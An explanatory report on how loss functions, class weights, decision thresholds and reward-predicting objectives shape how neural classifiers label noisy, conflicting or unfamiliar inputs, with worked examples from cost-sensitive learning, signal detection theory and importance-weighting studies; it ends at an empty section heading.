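# How training objectives and rewards shape the way learned systems classify ambiguous inputs

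## How an objective can affect the category given to an unclear input

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter is one example. Engineers usually build a classifier by collecting examples and running an automatic procedure that adjusts the program to make a chosen number, the training objective, as low (or as high) as it can. The choice of objective usually matters little for a sharp photograph of a cat, because almost any sensible objective leads to the label "cat". It matters more for an ambiguous input, which contains evidence for more than one category.

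### Loss, reward and gradient descent

Most classifiers are now artificial neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result on. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) uses the example of handwritten digits. The bottom layer receives the image's pixels, and the top layer outputs ten numbers that add up to one, which serve as the probabilities that the image shows a 0, a 1 and so on.

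The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Each training image comes with its correct digit, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from that digit, for instance by squaring the difference. For every weight, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, each using a small random batch of images, the average loss is low and the network gets most of the digits right.

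For a network with a single layer and a squared loss, the step has a simple form:

$$\text{change in weight} = \text{learning rate} \times (\text{target} - \text{output}) \times \text{input}$$

Suppose the target is 1, the output is 0.3, the input on this connection is 1, and the learning rate (a number the engineer picks) is 0.1. The weight goes up by 0.07, and next time the output is a little closer to 1. The size of the change depends on the remaining error, so once one feature has brought the output close to the target, the weights on the other features barely change, however informative those features are. This is one way a network can come to rely on a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in training but isn't what the designers meant the network to use.

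All of this is supervised learning, where every example comes with a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the system has no correct answer to compare with. It takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training changes the weights to make the total reward as large as possible. Yang and Wang's example is a program that moves through a virtual maze and collects a reward at the exit. A classifier can learn either way, since naming a category is also an action that can receive a high or low reward. Whoever writes the loss or the reward decides how much each kind of mistake counts, and can make some count more than others.

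### Noise, conflicting cues and unfamiliar inputs

A photograph of a wild mushroom can be hard for a phone app to label "poisonous" or "edible" for quite different reasons.

An input may be unclear because it is noisy, like a photograph taken at dusk with a shaking hand. In a standard neuroscience task, an animal watches a cloud of randomly moving dots and reports their overall direction. Yang and Wang adapt this task for a network by training it to report whether the average of a stream of noisy numbers is positive or negative. More evidence helps when an input is noisy, so a longer look or a second photograph may be enough to classify it.

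An input can also be unclear because its cues conflict. A sharp photograph can show a mushroom with the cap of an edible species and the pale gills of a poisonous one. A second photograph of the same mushroom won't help, because the first already shows both features clearly. The label depends on how much weight the system gives each cue.

The mushroom may also be unlike anything in the training data, for example because the app learned from European woodland and its user is in Australia. This is called an out-of-distribution input. It is arguably the worst case, since the cues can be clear and agree with each other but still suggest the wrong category. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found an example while studying how language models tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Laubrock fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity. It separated newspaper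 articles well but tended to reverse the two classes on short chat messages, because some properties that marked AI text in the newspaper marked human text in the chats.

### Encoding, cue weighting and the decision threshold

Keep the mushroom with the edible-looking cap and the pale gills. How could a change of objective turn its label from "edible" to "poisonous"?

The evidence can be expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of poison divided by the probability of no poison. Zero means the two are equally likely, and independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half of all local mushrooms are poisonous, the cap contributes −2 and the gills contribute +1.15. The sum is −0.85, which corresponds to a 0.30 probability of poison. If the app reports the more probable category, it labels the mushroom "edible".

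The objective can affect the encoding, which is the information the network's inner layers retain about the photograph before a category is chosen. If the engineers had built the app on an older network trained to sort mushrooms by colour, cap shape would never have helped to lower that network's loss, so its layers might have kept little information about it. Without the cap shape, only the +1.15 remains, the probability is 0.76, and the label changes to "poisonous".

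The objective can also change cue weighting, which is how strongly each retained feature counts towards a category. If the layers retain both cues but the loss counts errors on one deadly, pale-gilled species many times over, training might double the weight on the gills. The sum then becomes −2 + 2.3 = 0.3, the probability is 0.57, and the label is again "poisonous".

The objective can also change the decision threshold, which is how probable a category must be before the system reports it. The app gives the cap and gills the same weight as before, and the probability that the mushroom is poisonous is still 0.30. But the app now warns about anything above 0.1, so it again reports "poisonous".

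A single flipped label could mean that the app has lost information, that it uses the same information differently, or that it reaches the same conclusion but has a different policy for acting on it. Results from many photographs would distinguish these explanations, at least partly. An app that has lost information about cap shape will confuse species it used to separate, while an app with a lower threshold for warnings will warn more often about everything.

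### When to report the less probable category

A threshold of 0.1 sounds odd until one looks at the costs. Write $C_{FP}$ for the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive", here a warning about an edible mushroom) and $C_{FN}$ for the cost of a miss (a "false negative", here a poisonous mushroom that the app passes as edible). Let $p$ be the probability of poison given the photograph. A report of "poisonous" is wrong with probability $1-p$, so on average it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. A report of "edible" is wrong with probability $p$ and costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average. The warning is the cheaper report when

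$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

and collecting the terms with $p$ on one side gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same rule from a full table of costs. If correct answers also have costs, the same formula applies once the cost of the right answer is subtracted from the cost of the wrong one for each true class.

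If a miss is penalized nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the app should warn whenever the chance of poison exceeds 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. For 100 photographs like the one above, each with a 30% chance of poison, warning every time would produce 70 false alarms on average, for a total penalty of 70 × 1 = 70. Labeling them all edible would produce 30 misses on average, for a total penalty of 30 × 9 = 270. The app should therefore warn every time, even though about 70 of the 100 warnings will be wrong.

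These errors are all false alarms, so a user who saw only the labels might conclude that the app can't recognise an edible mushroom. But the app encodes the photographs as well as it did before, and its probability of 0.30 is still exactly right for them. The bias is the best available policy under those penalties, and only better evidence would reduce false alarms without raising the expected penalty.

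A bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, as Elkan (2001) illustrates in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In the example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it 20 dollars in annoyed customers. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a 100-dollar payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a 1,000-dollar payment when it is above about 4%. The threshold can therefore differ between inputs even if the evidence of fraud is identical.

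Choosing accuracy as the objective means penalizing false positives and false negatives equally. This puts the threshold at 0.5, a value that Elkan notes standard learning methods use implicitly. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the share of positive examples has the same effect as doubling the penalty for a false negative. So if only 1% of the examples are positive and the goal is accuracy, labelling everything negative is often the best choice, even if the result is useless.

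An engineer can apply the costs after training, by moving the threshold, or build them into training itself. For the mushroom app, Elkan's theorem on rebalancing amounts to giving every edible example one ninth of its former weight and leaving the threshold at 0.5. What does this do to the network's output? With a squared loss, the output $q$ that minimises the reweighted loss for an input with true probability $p$ is

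$$q = \frac{9p}{9p + (1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.30$ this comes to 0.79, which would badly overstate the danger if read as a probability. The new loss raises the log-odds of every photograph by the same amount, the logarithm of 9 or about 2.2, so a threshold of 0.5 on the new outputs selects exactly the mushrooms that a threshold of 0.1 selected on the old ones. This holds for an ideal learner, but a real network of limited size might also retain different features under the new loss, which would change the encoding as well. Elkan recommended learning from the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, partly because changing the balance of examples had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time.

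All of this depends on $p$ being roughly correct. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it assigns 30%, about 30% really are positive. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that a calibrated classifier needs only a new threshold when costs or class balance change. If the probabilities are overconfident, a new threshold is no longer guaranteed to be enough. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes fixed cost thresholds in general for this weakness. If the classifier still ranks its inputs correctly, testing thresholds on labelled examples and choosing the best one partly solves the problem, but for the mushroom in Australia even the ranking may be wrong.

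### Sensitivity and criterion

In a hearing test, a person who answers "yes, I heard it" on most trials may have sharp ears or may just tend to say yes. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s. The theory assumes that every trial produces some amount of evidence. The amounts form two bell curves of the same width, one for trials with a signal and one for trials without, and the curve for trials with a signal is centered on a higher value. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion.

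Two proportions describe the result: the hit rate $H$, which is the share of signals that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of non-signals that get one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The value $c$ tells how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between them, and a negative $c$ means a lean towards "yes".

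*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people in a memory test, shown below as A and B. This report adds observer C and the last column, which gives the total penalty over 100 signals and 100 non-signals if each miss has a penalty of 9 and each false alarm a penalty of 1.

| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct | $d'$ | $c$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
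| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 | 160 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 68 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.26 | 74% | 1.3 | 0 | 260 |

B and C are equally accurate, but for different reasons. C is worse at telling the classes apart, while B tells them apart as well as A does but has a lower threshold for answering "yes". B is less accurate than A, but it incurs less than half the cost and is close to the optimum. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the ideal criterion as $c = \ln\beta / d'$, where $\beta$ combines the base rates with the payoffs. If both classes are equally common and correct answers have zero cost, $\beta$ is $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$. The ideal criterion here is therefore $\ln(1/9)/2$, or about −1.1, which is the mushroom app's threshold of 0.1 in different units.

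The pattern also appears in real systems. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two language models on judging whether a request calls for an outside software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. Their sensitivity was about equal, but they erred in opposite directions, so a remedy for one would make the other worse.

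### What the labels leave open

$d'$ does not reliably measure the encoding, and $c$ does not reliably measure the threshold.

In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Their simulated observers classified lines of 5 cm and 7 cm as "short" or "long", always answering "long" when the apparent length exceeded 6 cm. The tails stretched or shrank the apparent length by 13% while this rule stayed fixed. The distortion was therefore purely perceptual, yet it changed $c$ and left $d'$ the same. Simulating undistorted lines with a shifted rule gave similar values of both, because $c$ is a relative measure. Sliding both curves to the right past a fixed criterion puts the same share of each curve above it as sliding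 the criterion to the left by the same distance. Likewise, inner layers that made every mushroom's gills come out paler would produce the same hits and false alarms as a lower threshold for warnings.

An exception is a task in which a signal is either present or truly absent, unlike sorting mushrooms or cats and dogs. If a distortion in such a task affects only the signal, only one of the curves moves, and $d'$ changes.

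Research on motivated perception, the hypothesis that wanting to see something changes what a person perceives and not only what they report, has the same ambiguity. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, attribute the effect of rewards to the decision alone. However, *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* reports that payoffs also shifted the contrast people reproduced in some trials.

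A fall in $d'$ doesn't show that the encoding got worse, either. Laubrock compared six language models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activity, separated human from AI texts well, with a median $d'$ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the kind of text. The $d'$ of the models' own answers was mostly near zero and sometimes clearly below it, and post-training lowered it by a further 0.34 on average. The models encoded the difference, but their answers didn't use it or used it backwards. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI authorship, although the AI messages in that collection relied more on verbs than the human ones did. Hits and false alarms alone would not distinguish this fault in cue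 weighting from poor encoding.

Changing only the threshold can still change the measured $d'$ if the two bell curves differ in width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testing whether the widths differ requires graded ratings rather than yes/no answers.

The criterion mixes several things. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool would be wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and found most of them reluctant to say yes. They then asked the reverse, whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models tested, the reluctance was almost entirely a preference for the word "No". This preference is a response bias in the strict sense, because it shifts what a system reports without changing what it encodes. It also isn't a threshold on the evidence. The other twelve models were still reluctant after the researchers subtracted that preference.

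Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, one of the reluctant models, to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had pushed towards "yes". Its criterion moved a long way, its sensitivity did not change significantly, and its accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Training the same model on the correct answers raised its accuracy to 0.78, more than doubled its sensitivity, and moved its criterion almost to neutral. Because accuracy rose in both cases, accuracy alone cannot show that only the second model became better at telling a useful tool from a harmful one.

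## Making one class count more: cats, dogs and images that are neither

For an ideal learner, weighting errors on one class nine times as heavily in the loss has the same effect as moving the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Real networks don't always behave this way. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and found that, after enough training, the weighting had hardly any effect on the labels the networks assigned.

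Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by a chosen number, usually to correct for training data that don't resemble the inputs the system will receive. For example, if a tenth of the training photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, but users will send equal numbers of both, counting each dog nine times as much as each cat gives the two classes equal total weight in the loss.

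### Seventeen weightings of the same photographs

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters, to tell cats from dogs. They used 5,000 photographs of each animal from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Because the two classes were the same size, the weights changed the objective without correcting any imbalance. They trained the network nine times with each weighting, from different random starting points, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) each time. The networks then labelled new photographs of cats and dogs, photographs from the other eight classes, such as frogs and ships, and 1,000 images of random noise. The only possible labels were "cat" and "dog".

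Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs called more images "dog". Later, the share converged to nearly the same value under every weighting. Vo (2025) repeated the experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, with weights of up to 128:1. By about epoch 230, whatever the weights, the networks gave the label "dog" to about 50% of the cats and dogs, which is the correct proportion, about 30% of the images from the other eight classes, and almost none of the noise.

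Equal shares could hide disagreement about individual images, so Byrd and Lipton also measured agreement. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a cat or dog photograph, and 74% on the label of an image from the other eight classes. Models with identical weights but different random starting points agreed slightly less, at 78% and 71%. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the weights, because the label for each weighting was a majority vote of nine runs, which varies less than a single run. With only two labels, models guessing at random would agree about half the time. Still, it's hard to find a large effect of the weights in these figures.

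The oddest result is that nearly every model classified nearly every noise image as a cat, including models trained with dogs weighted 256 times as heavily. By the threshold formula, an ideal learner with that weight should answer "dog" whenever the chance of a dog exceeds 1/257, or about 0.4%. Neither study explains the preference for cats. The training set was balanced and the unweighted loss didn't favour cats, so the preference probably depends on which side of the boundary the noise happens to fall. The models learned that boundary only from photographs of cats and dogs.

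The weights may have made little difference because each photograph shows either a cat or a dog, so the true probability is 0 or 1 and any threshold between them gives the same label. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. Every image then had at least a 5% chance of being labeled "dog", so an ideal learner should call everything "dog" once a dog counts more than 19 times as much as a cat. The real networks did not do this. They had enough capacity to fit the flipped labels too, and the weights again made little difference.

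### Why the effect fades

A classifier that is too small to fit all its training examples must get some wrong, and the class weights influence which ones. A large network can get them all right, so this trade-off doesn't arise, but its loss is still above zero. For two classes, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the network's score in favour of the correct class. This loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so training continues to change the network even after it classifies every training example correctly.

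In a two-dimensional example, two cats are at the points (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two dogs are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vertical coordinate doesn't distinguish cats from dogs, so the classifier's score is $s = a x_1 + b$. It answers "dog" when $s$ is positive, so the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = -b/a$. Each dog counts $k$ times as much as each cat.

Once the scores are large, the loss on an example is close to $e^{-m}$, and so is the strength with which the example pushes the boundary away from itself. For a cat $m$ is $a-b$, and for a dog it is $a+b$. The pushes balance when

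$$e^{-(a-b)} = k\,e^{-(a+b)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln k$$

With $k = 256$, $b$ is 2.77. The class weight has therefore added a fixed amount to every score, which amounts to a lower threshold for "dog". Meanwhile $a$ keeps growing, because a larger $a$ lowers the loss on all four points. The boundary lies at $-2.77/a$:

| $a$ | Boundary | Label of an unclear image at $x_1 = -0.4$ |
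|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.69 | dog |
| 10 | −0.28 | cat |
| 50 | −0.06 | cat |
| no limit | 0 | cat |

With equal weights, the model would label the unclear image "cat" throughout training. The weight of 256 changes that label for a while, until further training changes it back.

The line at zero is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on a linear classifier with this kind of loss always moves towards the maximum-margin one. As the scores grow, $e^{-m}$ becomes negligible for distant points compared with the nearest ones, so only the nearest points affect where the line ends up. Adding a thousand dogs at $x_1 = 5$ or giving the dogs more weight would not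 move the final line. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* by Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explains that giving a point a weight of three is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't change where the widest gap is.

### Is the drift fast enough?

One problem with this explanation is that the drift is slow. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the maximum-margin separator shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Byrd and Lipton trained their networks for about 625,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With those settings and cats weighted down to 1/256, $a$ in the example above would reach only about 8, and the boundary would still be a third of the way towards the cats. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) raise the same objection in general terms in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*,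 and add that for deep networks the drift has been proved rigorously only in limited settings.

Their own model doesn't need a margin. It uses a squared loss and assumes the network can give each training image whatever internal features lower the loss. Such a network can match every target exactly, and an error of zero stays zero when multiplied by 256. Weighted and unweighted training therefore end at the same outputs, but they learn the distinctions in a different order. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, unweighted training takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. For $R = 10$, that ratio is 3.2, but it falls to 1.13 with weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size.

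Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw this order in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without class weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150, but it couldn't tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With class weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. So early in training the weights can do more than shift a threshold, because the unweighted network hasn't yet learned to tell the rare digits apart. But the mathematical model covers only training images, so it can't predict how a network trained on cats and dogs will classify a frog.

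### What brings the weights back

The obvious remedy is to stop training early, as engineers often do anyway. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same. Engineers typically train BERT for three or four epochs on such a task, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs called "same" took over 100 epochs to settle. A weight whose effect would disappear with longer training can therefore still affect a model that people use.

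L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights inside the network, also restored part of the effect. In the example, if the penalty holds $a$ at 4 and leaves $b$ alone, the boundary stays at −0.69 however long training lasts, which may explain this result. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, switches off randomly chosen units during training. It doesn't penalise large weights, and it restored none of the effect. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2 regularisation, because the influence of a class weight then depends on a second setting unrelated to how serious each kind of error is.

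In a ResNet, a deeper type of network, the class weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs, but not when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training. This effect is harder to explain. Batch normalisation can't be working only by limiting the size of the network's weights, because the final layer's weights still grew large.

After subsampling, which discards some of one class's images, the networks assigned clearly more of every kind of input, including frogs, ships and noise, to the larger class. Weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo this. Removing images changes which points lie near the boundary, but weighting doesn't move any of the points.

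Vo confirmed most of this with 500 epochs and three runs per setting. On balanced data, L2 regularisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. When Vo kept between 4 and 16 times as many images of one class as of the other and weighted the loss to compensate, the weights made no difference even with L2 regularisation. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation above, which doesn't depend on balanced classes. Vo suspects that differences in training set size contributed. I would want a larger replication before drawing conclusions from this, because in another of Vo's experiments, networks told animals from vehicles with only about 50% accuracy, which suggests a fault in that set-up.

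Weights also keep their influence when the classifier can't separate its training data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common shortcut in which engineers keep a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer. The encoding can't change in this case, so any effect must come from cue weighting or the threshold. They found that weighting works, but that the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, is too small. If $\pi$ is the rare class's share of the data and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, then under a squared loss and bell-shaped classes the weight that equalises the two error rates is

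$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

For $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$ this gives a weight of 7, while the class ratio is 4. If $\delta$ is more than twice $\pi$, no weight is large enough. In tests on photographs of faces and of planes and trucks, weights from this formula worked better than the class ratio when only 20 examples were available for retraining.

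### Losses that don't forget the weights

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. Under cross-entropy, an example's push on the boundary shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so multiplying it by any fixed amount eventually makes no difference. They replaced the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/m$ for a score of $m$. Doubling all the scores then cuts every push to a quarter, so the ratios between the pushes stay the same. By their formula, the final boundary for the four points above is at about −0.73 when dogs count 256 times as much, so the unclear image at −0.4 would permanently be classified as a dog.

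The experiment used CIFAR-10 images, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set and equal numbers in the test set. Every network trained until it fitted all the training images. The table gives average test accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Loss | No weights | Dogs count 10 times as much | Dogs count 32 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
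| Polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

Without weights, the new loss does worse than cross-entropy, so its advantage comes from the weights. Early stopping did about as well, raising weighted cross-entropy from 57.8% to 62.5%, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for an unweighted network that also stopped early.

Logit adjustment corrects for unequal class frequencies without using weights. A logit is the raw score for a class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from its logit after training. If cats are ten times as common as dogs, "dog" gains $\ln 10$, or 2.3, relative to "cat". This is equivalent to changing the threshold, and training can't erase it because it happens afterwards. But adding 2.3 changes few labels if a network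 is overconfident and its scores are very large, so Menon and colleagues allow the correction to be multiplied by an adjustable factor. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class was 100 times as frequent as its rarest, the plain correction cut the average error per class from 27.2% to 22.6%, and the best factor cut it to 19.1%.

They also built the correction into the loss, which reduced the error to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect of this version should eventually fade too. When the loss has an exponential tail, adding a constant to a score is equivalent to multiplying the loss by another constant, so the correction amounts to importance weighting. Yet in their cat-and-dog test, the logit-adjusted loss reached 66.9%, close to the 67.3% of their polynomial loss, after they had tuned both. The networks had already fitted every training image, so if the predicted fading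 happens in practice, it must happen well after that point.

Logit adjustment offers no such guarantee for images that are neither cats nor dogs. According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), the adjusted loss assumes that each class looks the same in use as in training and that only the frequencies differ. A frog or a patch of noise breaks that assumption, and correcting for the number of dogs gives no reason to prefer either label.

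## Paying a classifier to abstain: what it does with noisy images

The cat-and-dog networks had only two labels, so they had to label even random noise as a cat or a dog. An engineer can also let a classifier abstain from choosing a category. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a network for a task that allows this. One network learned to predict the reward for each answer, and it abstained more often as the images became noisier. The other learned to name the correct class, as classifiers usually do, and it almost never abstained. On clean images, the two earned similar rewards.

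### When answering pays

The main example uses CIFAR-10, the collection that also supplied the cats and dogs. Its ten classes are equally common. Naming the correct class earns 1 point, naming a wrong one costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. If the most likely class has probability $p$, naming it earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-4) = 5p - 4$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.8, so a classifier should answer when it is more than 80% sure and otherwise abstain. This is the mushroom app's decision rule with abstaining added as a third option.

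The ordinary classifier is trained with cross-entropy, and its target for each photograph is the action with the highest reward. For a training photograph of an automobile, the target is always "automobile", which gives a reward of 1, because "abstain" gives 0. The network learns not to abstain because "abstain" is never the target.

The reward predictor has eleven outputs, one for each class and one for abstaining. For a photograph labelled "automobile", the correct outputs are 1 for that class, −4 for each of the other nine classes and 0 for abstaining. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual rewards, and the trained system chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. An ideal learner would predict $5p-4$ for a class with probability $p$, so it would abstain when no class had a probability above 80%, without anyone setting that threshold.

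### The best output for a network that can't see

What should either network do with an image that tells it nothing? Kang and colleagues define the optimal constant solution as the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is the correct output for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss.

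With a squared error, the best constant is the average of the correct outputs. A blind guess at any one class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The average for abstaining is 0, so the constant solution is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. A system that acts on this solution always abstains.

With cross-entropy, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data. For CIFAR-10, that means 10% for each class and 0% for abstaining. A system that acts on these probabilities will name a class even though all ten are equally likely under them.

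The constant solution depends on the training data as well as the payoffs. If 90% of the training photographs showed automobiles, a blind guess of "automobile" would earn 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. The reward predictor's constant solution would then be to answer "automobile" every time, even though the penalty for mistakes had not changed.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a network's outputs tend towards the optimal constant solution as its inputs become less like the training data. If so, the reward predictor should abstain more often on strange images, even without having trained on any.

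### Eight datasets and three losses

They tested the hypothesis on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. Some of the changes were artificial, such as added noise or blur. In the natural ones, networks trained on product photographs of household objects were tested on clip art of the same objects, and networks trained on skin images from some countries were tested on images from others. Besides cross-entropy and squared error, they used a loss for predicting quantities such as a person's age, where the network outputs both an estimate and a standard deviation.

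To measure how unfamiliar a collection of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training inputs. The score ranged from 0.5, when the classifier couldn't tell them apart, to 1, when it always could. They then measured how far the original network's outputs were from the constant solution. This distance generally shrank as the unfamiliarity score rose.

Kang and colleagues calculated this distance for each input and then averaged the distances. The order matters because a network that made confident but scattered guesses would also roughly match the label frequencies if its outputs were averaged first. The third loss also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero on strange inputs. In networks trained with this loss on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the predicted variance grew as the images became stranger, as the hypothesis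 requires.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest. To make the change of reviewers more pronounced, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would probably bring the outputs closer to the constant solution.

In a comparison of the two kinds of network on four of the image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and its advantage grew. An ordinary classifier always answers, so with accuracy $a$ its average reward is $5a-4$ per image. That is 0.5 at 90% accuracy but $-1.5$ at 50%, a loss that abstaining would have avoided.

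The comparison favors the reward predictor, though, because the 80% rule wasn't applied to the ordinary classifier, which also produces probabilities. Kang and colleagues did include an "oracle", a classifier with that rule, and the reward predictor's results were fairly close to the oracle's. But they calibrated the oracle on the unfamiliar images, which a real user couldn't do in advance. They didn't include a classifier calibrated on clean images that abstains below 80%, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the training objective and how much from having a sensible rule for when to abstain. Kang and colleagues say that better methods of abstaining probably exist.

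### How the features fade

To the weighted sum of the features from the layer below, each unit also adds a bias, a learned number that is the same for every input. Its total can be written as

$$|w|\,|\phi|\cos\theta + b$$

where $|w|$ and $|\phi|$ are the lengths of the lists of weights and features, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $b$ is the bias. Training adjusts the weights until they line up with the features of the training images. The features of a noisy image tend to point in other directions, so $\cos\theta$ is smaller and the layer passes on a weaker signal. The next layer weakens it again. After enough layers little of the image is left, and the biases decide the output.

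Kang and colleagues checked these steps in a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the weighted features in the later layers became smaller than those of clean images. A smaller share of the features also lay along the main directions of the next layer's weights. They then calculated the networks' output with all the features at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases. The result closely matched the constant solution for both cross-entropy and predicted rewards.

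The same trends appeared in a ResNet50, a much larger network, trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artworks. Adding or removing normalisation layers made little difference. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) had already reported a related pattern, in which the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near a single point.

An example with invented numbers shows why the same weakening of features leads the reward predictor to abstain and the ordinary classifier to keep answering. Suppose the reward predictor's final layer has a bias of −3.5 for "automobile", and the features of a clean automobile photograph add 4.5, for a predicted reward of 1. In the ordinary classifier, all ten biases are zero, and the features of the same photograph add 7 to the score for "automobile" and nothing to the other scores. Suppose noise then shrinks the features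 in both networks by the same proportion.

| Feature strength left | Predicted reward for "automobile" | Reward predictor | Probability of "automobile" | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | automobile | 0.99 | automobile |
| 70% | −0.35 | abstain | 0.94 | automobile |
| 50% | −1.25 | abstain | 0.79 | automobile |
| 10% | −3.05 | abstain | 0.18 | automobile |

The ordinary classifier's confidence drops sharply, but "automobile" keeps the highest score, so its label never changes. The reward predictor has to overcome a bias of −3.5 before it answers, and it abstains once the features have lost 22% of their strength. With an 80% confidence threshold, the ordinary classifier would also abstain, but only after the features had lost about 49%. In this example, the noise damages the encoding equally in both networks, and the objective affects the decision through the biases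 and what counts as an answer.

### What the theorem assumes

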